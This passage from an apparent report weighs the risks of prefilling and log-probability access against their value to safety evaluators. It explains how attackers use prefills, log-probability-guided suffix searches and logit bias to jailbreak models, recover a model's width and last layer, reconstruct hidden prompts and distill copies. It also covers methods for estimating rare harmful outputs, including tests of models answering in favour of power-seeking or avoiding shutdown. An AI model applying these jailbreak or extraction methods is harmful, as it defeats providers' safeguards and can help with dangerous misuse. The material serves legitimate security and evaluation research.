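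The results of Qi and colleagues give a rough idea of how closely an attack can match prefilling by changing only the request. Their suffix attack searched for characters to add to the request that would make the model likely to open by agreeing. It succeeded on 36.5 percent of instructions, compared with 42.1 percent for a five-token prefill on the same model. However, the search normally needs the model's weights, and a suffix found on an open-weight model may not work on a closed one.

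How much a ban on prefilling slows an attacker down depends on how often the model would write the harmful opening unprompted. In the embezzlement example, a prefill gave a 90 percent chance of harm on the first try, while an ordinary request gave 5.4 percent. Without the prefill, the attacker would need about 42 tries to reach 90 percent, which is easy to do. If the model wrote that opening only once in a million answers, the attacker would need about two and a half million tries. A ban therefore protects best when a model almost never begins a harmful answer but would readily finish one, as Qi and colleagues found with Llama 2. It adds less to a model that has learned to recover partway through, or to one that other jailbreaks already defeat, as Hughes and colleagues showed with altered requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

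### What safety researchers lose

Prefilling lets researchers, like attackers, write an opening that the model would produce once in a million answers and see immediately what comes next. Studies of alignment and jailbreaks often depend on it, according to *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues. So do protocols for AI control, which aim to keep a model safe to use even if it is untrustworthy. One kind of test shows a model a record in which it has apparently begun to misbehave and checks whether it continues.

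These tests become harder to interpret if the model notices that someone else wrote its words. Wang and colleagues inserted answers that went against models' consistent preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 percent of the inserted answers as foreign and never wrongly flagged one of its own. Models also often returned to their usual choice without mentioning the insertion. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. In longer tasks, models sometimes disowned the inserted turns, depending on the dataset, hidden formatting and whether the task had succeeded.

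A model that recognises an inserted answer may recover from it more easily than from its own mistake, so a good result on a prefilled test could make the model seem safer than it is. This makes prefilling a less dependable research tool on recent models than it was on Llama 2. However, Opus 4.5 still failed to identify most of the inserted answers, so the tests remain somewhat useful.

After a provider bans prefilling, it can still run such tests on its own models, but outsiders have to trust its results or use substitutes. They can still invent complete earlier turns, but on Anthropic's newest models, changing the text before a reasoning block means giving up that reasoning, which makes the test less like normal use. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* points out that prefilling is easily available on open-weight models, so researchers can also use those, but the results may not hold for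 Claude or GPT.

A provider could avoid much of this loss by keeping prefilling for approved researchers. The commenter who opposed Sanders thought that if a provider combined strong protection against jailbreaks with a version of the model for researchers that doesn't refuse, the benefits would probably outweigh the drawbacks. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program covers some retired models that predate the ban and may still accept prefills. Evaluators would learn more about current risks if they could also prefill the models that replaced these.

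## What outsiders can extract from log-probabilities

Log-probabilities are a risk because outsiders can use them to work out parts of a model's design, train a copy of it, or tell whether a jailbreak attempt is getting closer to success. Withholding them can't make an answer safer, because returning them doesn't change the answer's text.

### Why outputs give away a model's width

In March 2024, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities showed that ordinary API access was enough to recover a small part of a commercial model (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). The models they attacked are no longer current, but later attacks exploit the same fact about how language models compute scores.

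Just before it scores the vocabulary, a model holds its summary of the context as a list of numbers, the hidden state. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, or width, h. The model's last layer is a grid of weights, W, with one row for each token:

scores = W × hidden state

GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the Llama models that Carlini and colleagues mention have widths between 4,096 and 8,192. If every score comes from the same few thousand numbers, the scores can't vary independently. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two, each list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. Two lists would normally be enough to determine the plane, and every later list would be a weighted sum of those two.

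An attacker can therefore find the model's width, h, by collecting lists of scores for many random prompts and counting how many are independent. Rounding errors can make dependent lists look independent, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the lists vary in each direction. The variation drops sharply after h directions. On five of six open-weight models, the result was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively used only 757 directions.

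The same calculation also yields the last layer's weights, but multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. Different weights can produce identical outputs, so nobody can recover the exact weights from outputs alone.

### From five log-probabilities to all of them

OpenAI's API returned only the top five log-probabilities, and the top five tokens change from prompt to prompt. Carlini and colleagues got round this with logit bias. They added a large bias, B, to four tokens of their choice, which lifted them into the top five alongside the usual winner, R. Softmax subtracts the same amount from every score in a list, so that amount cancels when two tokens are compared:

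score of token − score of R = logprob of token − logprob of R − B

Each request revealed the scores of four tokens, and repeating it with other tokens revealed the rest. Finding only the model's width, h, required scores for slightly more than h tokens per prompt instead of the whole vocabulary.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
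| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the attack, confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers didn't extract the last layers of the three newer models.

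The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it has about 131 million weights, or roughly 2 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layer before it. They thought knowing the last layer might improve other attacks but saw no immediate practical consequences, so for now the harm is the loss of a trade secret.

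### What OpenAI and Google changed

In a blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the researchers report that Google changed its API during the 90-day disclosure period and that OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. A customer who complained in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* had noticed that the bias still changed which token the model produced but no longer changed the reported log-probabilities.

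This change made the attack more expensive but did not end it, because the model's choice of token also reveals information. At temperature zero, an attacker can raise the bias on a token until the model picks it. The bias needed equals the gap between that token's score and the highest-scoring token's. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) says this search was still possible on OpenAI's API more than a year after the change.

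Carlini and colleagues also showed that an attack could still work under tighter limits than OpenAI's. Suppose an API returns only the top log-probability and allows only a bias of 0 or −1. In the embezzlement example, "Embezzling" has a probability of 90 percent and "Start" has 6 percent. A bias of −1 on "Start" raises "Embezzling" to about 93.5 percent, and the attacker can calculate the original 6 percent from that rise.

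| What the API allows | Requests per score | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities, any logit bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability only, bias of 0 or −1 | 1 | 6.1 |
| No log-probabilities, any logit bias | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Removing log-probabilities while keeping logit bias multiplies the number of requests an attack needs by about 15. For the larger GPT-3.5 model, that might raise the cost from $800 to around $12,000, which a competitor could easily afford.

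### Is the leak worth closing?

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the variation dropped off between 4,600 and 4,650 directions. They guessed the true width was 4,096, since developers traditionally choose powers of two and a few hundred faulty outputs would have inflated the count. From that width, they guessed the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token. OpenAI kept the true width secret, so outsiders can't check either guess.

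The two papers differ more over what providers should do. Carlini and colleagues listed defences, such as replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, refusing requests that combine bias with log-probabilities, or adding noise. They also padded GPT-2 Small's last layer to make the model look 1,024 numbers wide. Finlayson and colleagues thought providers didn't need to change their APIs. They argued that knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model, and that customers can use the same measurements to check which model a provider is really running. They also pointed out that developers use logit bias to block unwanted tokens and control what a model writes.

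Their argument is convincing about the width but less so about full probabilities, which they also made cheaper to obtain. Cheaper access can increase the threat of model copying and hidden prompt recovery, a concern they dismissed because both threats were already known.

### Attacks since 2024

More precise recovery of the last layer quickly becomes impractical as models get larger. Most models rescale hidden states to a fixed length before the last layer, which places them on a sphere. The last layer stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker who finds the ellipsoid can remove much of the scrambling. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4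 Turbo's prices. By a rough extrapolation, fitting the ellipsoid to a model of that size would then take thousands of years with their software.

Finding a model's width no longer requires logit bias. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed an API that returns only the log-probability of each sampled token. The attacker must then wait for the same few thousand tokens to appear after each of thousands of prompts. To speed this up, the researchers set the temperature to 2 and used prompts made of unusual characters, such as Braille, Hebrew and emoji, which spread the model's probability over many possible next tokens.

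Across 32 open-weight models, Ellis and colleagues' estimates of the width were off by 23 percent on average. They were exactly right for four models and wrong by about half or more in the worst cases. The attack needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the earlier one, with a median of about 400 billion. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, the median attack would cost $400,000 and yield an approximate width. A provider that fixed the temperature at 1 would raise the price further. The researchers didn't try the attack on a commercial API.

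An API that returned only text would still leave other clues to a model's size. Ellis and colleagues describe a method by Li (2026) that estimates the number of parameters by asking obscure factual questions, since larger models memorise more facts. They also used response times to estimate the number of layers, although that calculation also needs the model's width. Withholding log-probabilities can therefore make the exact architecture much harder to find, but it can't keep the model's approximate size secret.

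Published accounts differ on what APIs still offer. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major provider offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. Ellis and colleagues say that most providers now return one log-probability per token and no longer accept logit bias. However, OpenAI still has a help page explaining how to use logit bias. Differences between models from the same company probably explain some of the disagreement.

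### Hidden prompts and other people's data

Log-probabilities can also reveal text in the model's context that the user can't see, such as a system prompt, because each one depends on the whole context. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* describes attacks that reconstruct a hidden system prompt from the probabilities at each step of the answer. For most companies, a stolen system prompt is a commercial loss, but it could also help an attacker find gaps in the instructions.

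In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) asked three open-weight models whether an image contained a certain object. The models' scores for "Yes" and "No" revealed little beyond what affected the answer, such as how blurred the image was. Given more of the top scores, simple classifiers could also infer details the question hadn't mentioned. When the question was about a blue sphere, these included the sphere's size and material and, to some degree, the other objects in the scene.

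This leak harms privacy when an application puts somebody else's picture or document into the context and passes the log-probabilities on to the user. A user who supplied the picture learns nothing new from them. The application's developer can prevent this direct leak by keeping the log-probabilities on its own server.

Some leaks hardly seem worth preventing. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred from a single API call that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 stored their scores in a 16-bit number format, while GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32 bits.

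### Training a copy

Distillation is a larger commercial threat, because the student model learns what the teacher can do. When the student learns from text, each training step raises the probability of the one token that the teacher happened to write. With the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from every possible token at once by minimising

loss = −(sum over all tokens of a × log b)

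where a is the teacher's probability for a token and b is the student's. In the embezzlement example, one sampled answer shows only that the teacher began with "Embezzling", while the probabilities also show the 6 percent for "Start". To estimate that 6 percent to within about one percentage point by counting, the student's developer would need more than 500 samples.

A student model can learn the same things from a teacher model's text as from its log-probabilities, but it needs more data. If the teacher samples at a temperature of 1 and discards no tokens, the student's loss on the sampled text, averaged over many samples, equals its loss on the teacher's full probabilities.

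Training on another model's probabilities can greatly reduce the data needed. In a speech recognition experiment for *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a model on 3 percent of their data. It classified 44.5 percent of test frames correctly when trained on ordinary labels, and 57.0 percent when trained on probabilities from a model that had used all the data. Training on all the data gave 58.9 percent. This result overstates what a language model's API would offer, because the experiment used the full set of probabilities instead of only the top 20.

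A distiller could try to recover the missing probabilities, but this would take an enormous number of requests. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering each full list from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would take about 800 requests, even after expensive preparation. A training set of a billion tokens would therefore take 800 billion requests. The practical concern is the few log-probabilities that the API returns with each token, and even those are awkward to use if the student model's vocabulary differs from the teacher's.

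A model can learn a great deal from another model's text alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained Qwen 2.5 32B on about 800,000 written examples, most of them worked reasoning, without using the teacher model's probabilities. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, while the same base model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47.0 percent.

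Distillers also target Claude, whose API doesn't return log-probabilities. Anthropic says distillers especially want Claude's reasoning, which is why the company ties encrypted reasoning to the original conversation. Hiding the reasoning probably protects a reasoning model more than hiding its log-probabilities does.

Withholding log-probabilities makes distillation less efficient, perhaps by a lot for a distiller who can collect only a few samples, but it doesn't stop a campaign with thousands of accounts. The harm it reduces is partly commercial. Google's threat analysts called distillation a form of intellectual property theft in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models*. Withholding log-probabilities may also slow the spread of capable models without safeguards, though by how much is unknown.

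### Following the numbers to a jailbreak

Log-probabilities can show someone looking for a jailbreak which of a hundred refused attempts came closest to working, which they may not be able to tell from the text alone. The suffix search that Qi and colleagues used needed the model's weights, but an attacker can run a cruder version through an API that returns log-probabilities.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used log-probabilities to guide an attack in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024). They put each harmful request into a hand-written template, added a suffix and changed the suffix at random. They kept a change if it made the answer more likely to begin with a word such as "Sure", and otherwise undid it and tried another.

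The advantage is greatest when a harmful opening is rare. Suppose a change to the suffix raises the opening's probability from one in a million to two in a million. If the API reports that token's log-probability, an attacker can detect the doubling with one request before the change and one after. Detecting it by counting answers would take millions of requests. About 18 more doublings would bring the probability to around 50 percent, and the attacker can measure each one the same way.

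The search made a large difference on some models, including Llama 2, where the template failed by itself but succeeded on nearly every request when combined with the search. On several less cautious models, the template alone was enough. These results compare the search with no search, so they don't show how well a text-only search would have done with the same number of attempts.

Attackers have good alternatives to log-probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues also broke the Claude models of the time, which returned no log-probabilities, by prefilling answers or reusing attacks developed on other models. Hughes and colleagues succeeded without log-probabilities by sending many randomly altered requests. Withholding log-probabilities therefore makes jailbreaking harder mostly on models that refuse very reliably. It does little if the provider lets users set logit bias, because an attacker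 could measure how much bias "Sure" needs to become the model's first word. Measuring this to within a tenth of a point takes about ten requests.

This use is the most directly connected of the three to catastrophic misuse, since a jailbreak could give someone help with a weapon. Limiting access to log-probabilities probably protects current systems less than the 2024 results suggest. A reasoning model reasons before it answers, so the probability of "Sure" depends on text that the attacker can't see and that changes from one request to the next. A separate classifier can also block a harmful answer however likely the model was to write it, and the attacker can't learn from the model's log-probabilities how close the classifier came to letting it through.

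## Using log-probabilities to measure rare harmful outputs

Attackers can use log-probabilities to see whether a rare harmful answer is becoming more likely, but safety evaluators can also use them to measure how rare it is.

### Counting and calculating

An evaluator without log-probabilities has to count harmful answers. If a prompt produces one with probability p, the number of independent samples needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one is

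n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a harmful output has a probability of one in a million, an evaluator needs about 3 million samples to be fairly confident of seeing it at least once. At 200 tokens per answer and an illustrative price of $12 per million tokens, testing one prompt would cost about $7,200. Estimating the rate to within about 10 percent requires around 100 sightings, which would take 100 million samples and cost $240,000. If 3 million samples contain nothing harmful, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the probability is below one in a million, but can't tell whether it is one in ten million or one in a trillion.

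The probability of one specified string can be calculated instead:

log P(string) = sum over its tokens of log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

A string of 12 tokens has a probability of one in a million if each token has a probability of about 32 percent given the ones before it. None of these tokens is rare, so an API that returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position would show all of them. The string's probability applies to sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded.

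The API must also let the evaluator score text that the model didn't generate. An evaluator who can prefill answers can supply the first token of the string, read the log-probability of the second, and continue to the end. Without prefilling, they see probabilities only along the answers the model produces, which are nearly always refusals. Anthropic bans prefilling on its newest models, so access to log-probabilities alone would not make this calculation possible there.

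### One harm in many wordings

The probability of one harmful string is only a lower bound on the probability of harm. If a model could give the same dangerous instructions in ten thousand wordings, each with a probability of one in a billion, it would give them about once in 100,000 answers. An evaluator who scored only one wording would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten thousand. Scoring every wording is impossible, since even GPT-2 has about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens.

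With a reasoning model, the evaluator must also average over the reasoning that precedes the answer:

P(answer) = sum over all possible reasoning of P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to comply with a harmful request in only one in a million runs. The probability of a particular harmful answer is 0.9 after that reasoning and one in a trillion after any other, so its true probability is about 0.9 in a million. An evaluator who sampled a thousand runs and calculated the answer's probability after the reasoning in each would almost certainly report one in a trillion. Scoring the answer with log-probabilities takes little compute, but it doesn't help find the rare reasoning, especially if the API hides it.

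### Sampling from a less safe copy

An evaluator with the model's weights can deal with the many wordings by making a copy that fails more often. In importance sampling, the evaluator samples from the altered copy and gives each harmful answer a weight:

estimated probability of harm = average of (harmful? 1 or 0) × P_original(answer) / P_altered(answer)

If the altered copy is 500 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/500 of an answer. To calculate this weight, the evaluator needs the log-probability of the whole answer under both models.

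In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made such copies by adding a vector to the model's internal activity that pushed it away from refusing. To show how much ordinary testing misses, they first gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks and compared a single greedy answer with 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1.

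| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the model that judged the answers could inflate the last column. Wrongly flagging one harmless answer in 10,000 would be enough to flag about 63 percent of requests. The choice of judge also matters. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks that used less common languages had a success rate of 96.0 percent according to keyword matching, but 2.7 percent according to a model that scored the answers.

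Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to get roughly the same estimates as ordinary sampling while generating 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But they checked their estimates against counts from 10,000 samples, which is too few to check the much smaller probabilities they also report, so those are less certain. For example, they estimate that Phi-4 had a five in a trillion chance of helping with a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The riskiest of 25 rewordings raised that to 1.5 in a thousand. Even if the lower figure is badly wrong, testing one wording of a request can mislead testers about how the model will respond to others.

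In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights directly, which let them estimate much rarer events. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, such as the appearance of certain tokens, they needed over 800 times less computation on average than ordinary sampling. They tested small models, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters, on events whose true probabilities they could check independently. The main difficulty was making all the ways an event could happen more likely by similar amounts. If the altered model almost never produces a wording that the original sometimes uses, the estimate will usually omit it and be too low.

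Both methods need access to the model's weights, so a public API that returns log-probabilities wouldn't be enough to run them. Angell and colleagues suggest that future methods might need only prefilling and the model's output scores. They also give a formula that extends their method to reasoning models, but haven't tested it.

### Forecasting from a small test

A test may contain a few hundred requests, while a deployed model answers billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a model would behave at the larger scale. They call the chance that a particular request produces a particular behaviour the request's elicitation probability. Even when no request in a test produces the behaviour, some have higher elicitation probabilities than others. Measuring how quickly the highest ones rise as the test grows can help predict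 what will happen at a larger scale.

Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the highest score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

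Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from -6 to -4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be about -2.7 at 10,000 requests and -1.8 at 100,000. The riskiest of those 100,000 requests would have about a 1.7 percent chance of producing the behaviour.

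Jones and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained without refusals wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. In most experiments, the researchers used log-probabilities to calculate the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of an important keyword within it. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

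| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the later requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance that at least one answer matches the harmful sentence, forecast from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the share was 86 percent. If the 72 percent and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Those large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk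 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method.

To allow for different wordings, the researchers also sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords. The average error fell to 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. These forecasts covered an easier range, since 500 samples can't measure a probability as small as one in a million. This method was also much more expensive because it required at least a million answers for each substance tested.

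The method also worked reasonably well for ordinary system prompts. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 of these and asked Claude multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its weights elsewhere. When no prompt in the small test made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the method's average error in predicting the highest probability was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

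The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, far fewer than a real deployment would receive. The researchers also assumed that future requests would resemble the test requests, but attackers have good reason to send different ones. Angell and colleagues reported accurate forecasts from 30 percent of a set of reworded requests to the other 70 percent, but they split the set at random, so both parts could contain rewordings of the same request.

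Developers might also make models easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training an agent on tasks split into a small set, used to make the forecast, and a larger set that simulates deployment. The aim is to make the agent's worst case in the larger set predictable from its results on the small one.

### Methods that look inside the model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare inputs rather than rare answers to a fixed input. Using greedy decoding, they estimated how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. Rare inputs matter if a model behaves badly only when its input contains an unusual signal, such as a clue that testing has ended.

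They tested three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random input, including Spanish words and fragments of Python code. For each combination of model and input type, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

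Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs likely to produce the token. One assumed that each input token contributed separately, while the other changed one token at a time and could account for combinations. A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, split the model's internal activity into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turned n real examples into n² artificial ones, and it didn't require finding an input that produced the token. The simplest method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

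The two forms of importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method. The bell-curve method barely improved on guessing the same probability for every token. It was also the only one of the four that could have worked from output scores alone, so an API that returned every log-probability would not have supported the three better methods.

Wu and Hilton still thought methods that don't search for examples were promising, because some failures may be too hard to find. In an extreme case, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256, but it's easy to estimate how often a random input will do so. A developer could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of a harmful output without first finding an input that causes it. These are possible uses for much larger models, but the experiments covered only single tokens.

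Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had corrected for this with an adjustment fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice. The recombination method avoided zeros but usually overestimated the risk. Which method was best depended on how heavily the researchers penalised underestimates relative to overestimates. An auditor checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates the risk to one that returns zero.

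### Detecting silent changes to a model

Safety test results may no longer apply if the provider changes the model without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The researchers send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the most likely tokens with their log-probabilities. Because of rounding and differences between servers, the log-probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed. The researchers therefore average them over several replies, measure how far the averages have moved since an earlier batch, and check whether shuffling the replies between the two batches often produces a gap as large.

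The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. The detection score in the table is the chance that a test rates an altered model as more different than an unaltered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
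| Comparing the text of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probabilities had a modest overall advantage over the algebra questions, and an auditor could afford a few hundred dollars a year for an important model. They helped more with small changes. An auditor using them could reliably detect the removal of about one in a thousand of a model's weights, compared with about one in sixteen using the algebra questions.

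Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect a hosting company to run the published version. They found none on the 19 OpenAI services they monitored. They had no independent confirmation of the changes, and of the providers they asked, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The test can't show whether a change came from new hardware or a new model, or whether it made the model less safe, but auditors can use it to decide when to repeat safety tests.

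The same test is impossible on services that don't return log-probabilities. Only 23 percent of the working services the researchers reached through OpenRouter returned them. A provider could also recognise the test and send stored replies, but it would risk getting caught when other answers changed.

### The developers' complaint

Developers also use log-probabilities to decide when to trust an answer. If a developer uses a model to check whether a contract contains a certain clause, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 51 percent and "no" 49 percent, the developer can have a person review the contract. A "yes" looks the same in the text whether its probability was 51 percent or 99 percent.

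O'Reilly's article argues that providers make models less reliable by withholding log-probabilities, and that reliability becomes a safety matter when people use models in medicine or law. It says that Anthropic has never returned log-probabilities and that OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models. It calls on providers to return at least the top 20 for every token, including reasoning tokens, and suggests a separate API for developers who want more control.

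The complaint is strongest for models that answer directly. A reasoning model may reach an answer before it writes the visible text, so "yes" can have a probability near 100 percent even if another run would have reached "no". Developers can check for this variation by sending the request several times, which works without log-probabilities but costs more. The article's proposal to show log-probabilities throughout the reasoning would expose some of this uncertainty but also give distillers the material that providers most want to protect.

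### How much access auditors need

Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activity, and gray-box access lies between the two. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside auditors need more than black-box access. Research on rare failures supports this position, since the best methods of estimating those failures need the model's weights or internal activity.

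*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and says it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. Black-box testing also covers the system as it would run in practice, including any filters around the model. An estimate made from the weights might greatly exaggerate the risk to customers if a separate classifier would block most of the harmful answers. Auditors therefore need black-box tests even when they have the weights.

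Leaks are a serious objection to giving log-probabilities to everyone, but less so to giving them to evaluators the provider has vetted. A provider could divide access roughly as follows.

| User | Access | What they could measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Text | Failures common enough to appear in samples | Jailbreaks by repeated attempts |
| Approved researchers | Prefilling and a limited number of log-probabilities | Probability of specified strings, forecasts, silent changes | Stolen accounts, guided jailbreak searches |
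| Contracted auditors and government institutes | Weights and internal activity, on the provider's computers | Rare harm across many wordings | Theft of the weights |

A quota on log-probabilities would protect against some leaks better than others. Scoring a 12-token sentence after 100,000 prompts takes 1.2 million log-probabilities. Finding the width of a model with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state would take about 17 million, and someone distilling the model might want a billion or more. A quota of a few million would allow useful forecasts while making it much harder to find the width or distill the model. It wouldn't stop a guided search for a jailbreak, which can succeed with far fewer. Rounding each probability to the nearest power of two would slow that search and matter little to an evaluator whose forecasts are often off by more than a factor of two.

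Companies can already vet people by identity, as Anthropic's checks for Mythos 5.2 show, but evaluators get only the access each company is willing to give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-release tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, as examples of deeper access. It also cites pilots with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, but describes gray-box and white-box access as still highly limited. Deeper access doesn't necessarily include log-probabilities, because a company might instead let evaluators test a model without its filters or read its reasoning.

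Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators have recently gained more access to models' reasoning and longer test periods, but they still often get only black-box access, and days instead of weeks to run their tests. Short deadlines make log-probabilities more valuable, because an evaluator sampling ten answers a second would need about three and a half days to collect 3 million answers to a single prompt.

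## Open-weight models, where users choose the settings

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can prefill its answers, read every log-probability and run it at any temperature, whether they want to evaluate it or attack it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the smaller of its two models needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. With prefilling alone, Struppek and colleagues got harmful answers to almost all their requests from nearly every open-weight model they tested.

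Most people who run open-weight models aren't trying to bypass their safeguards, but they still need a temperature setting. The easiest choice is the developer's recommendation or the software's default.

### What developers recommend

Developers usually publish recommended settings on a model card, the page that accompanies the weights.

| Model | Use | Temperature | Top-p | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
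| Qwen3.8-27B | Reasoning | 1.0 | 0.95 | Top-k 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Direct answers | 0.7 | 0.80 | Top-k 20, presence penalty 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August 2026) | Agents | 1.0 | 0.95 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August 2026) | Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 | |
| Kimi K3 | Agents | 1.0 | 1.0 | |
| Kimi K3 | Everything else | 1.0 | 0.95 | |
| gpt-oss-20b | Sample code | 1.0 | Not set | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | All | 0.6 | 0.9 | |

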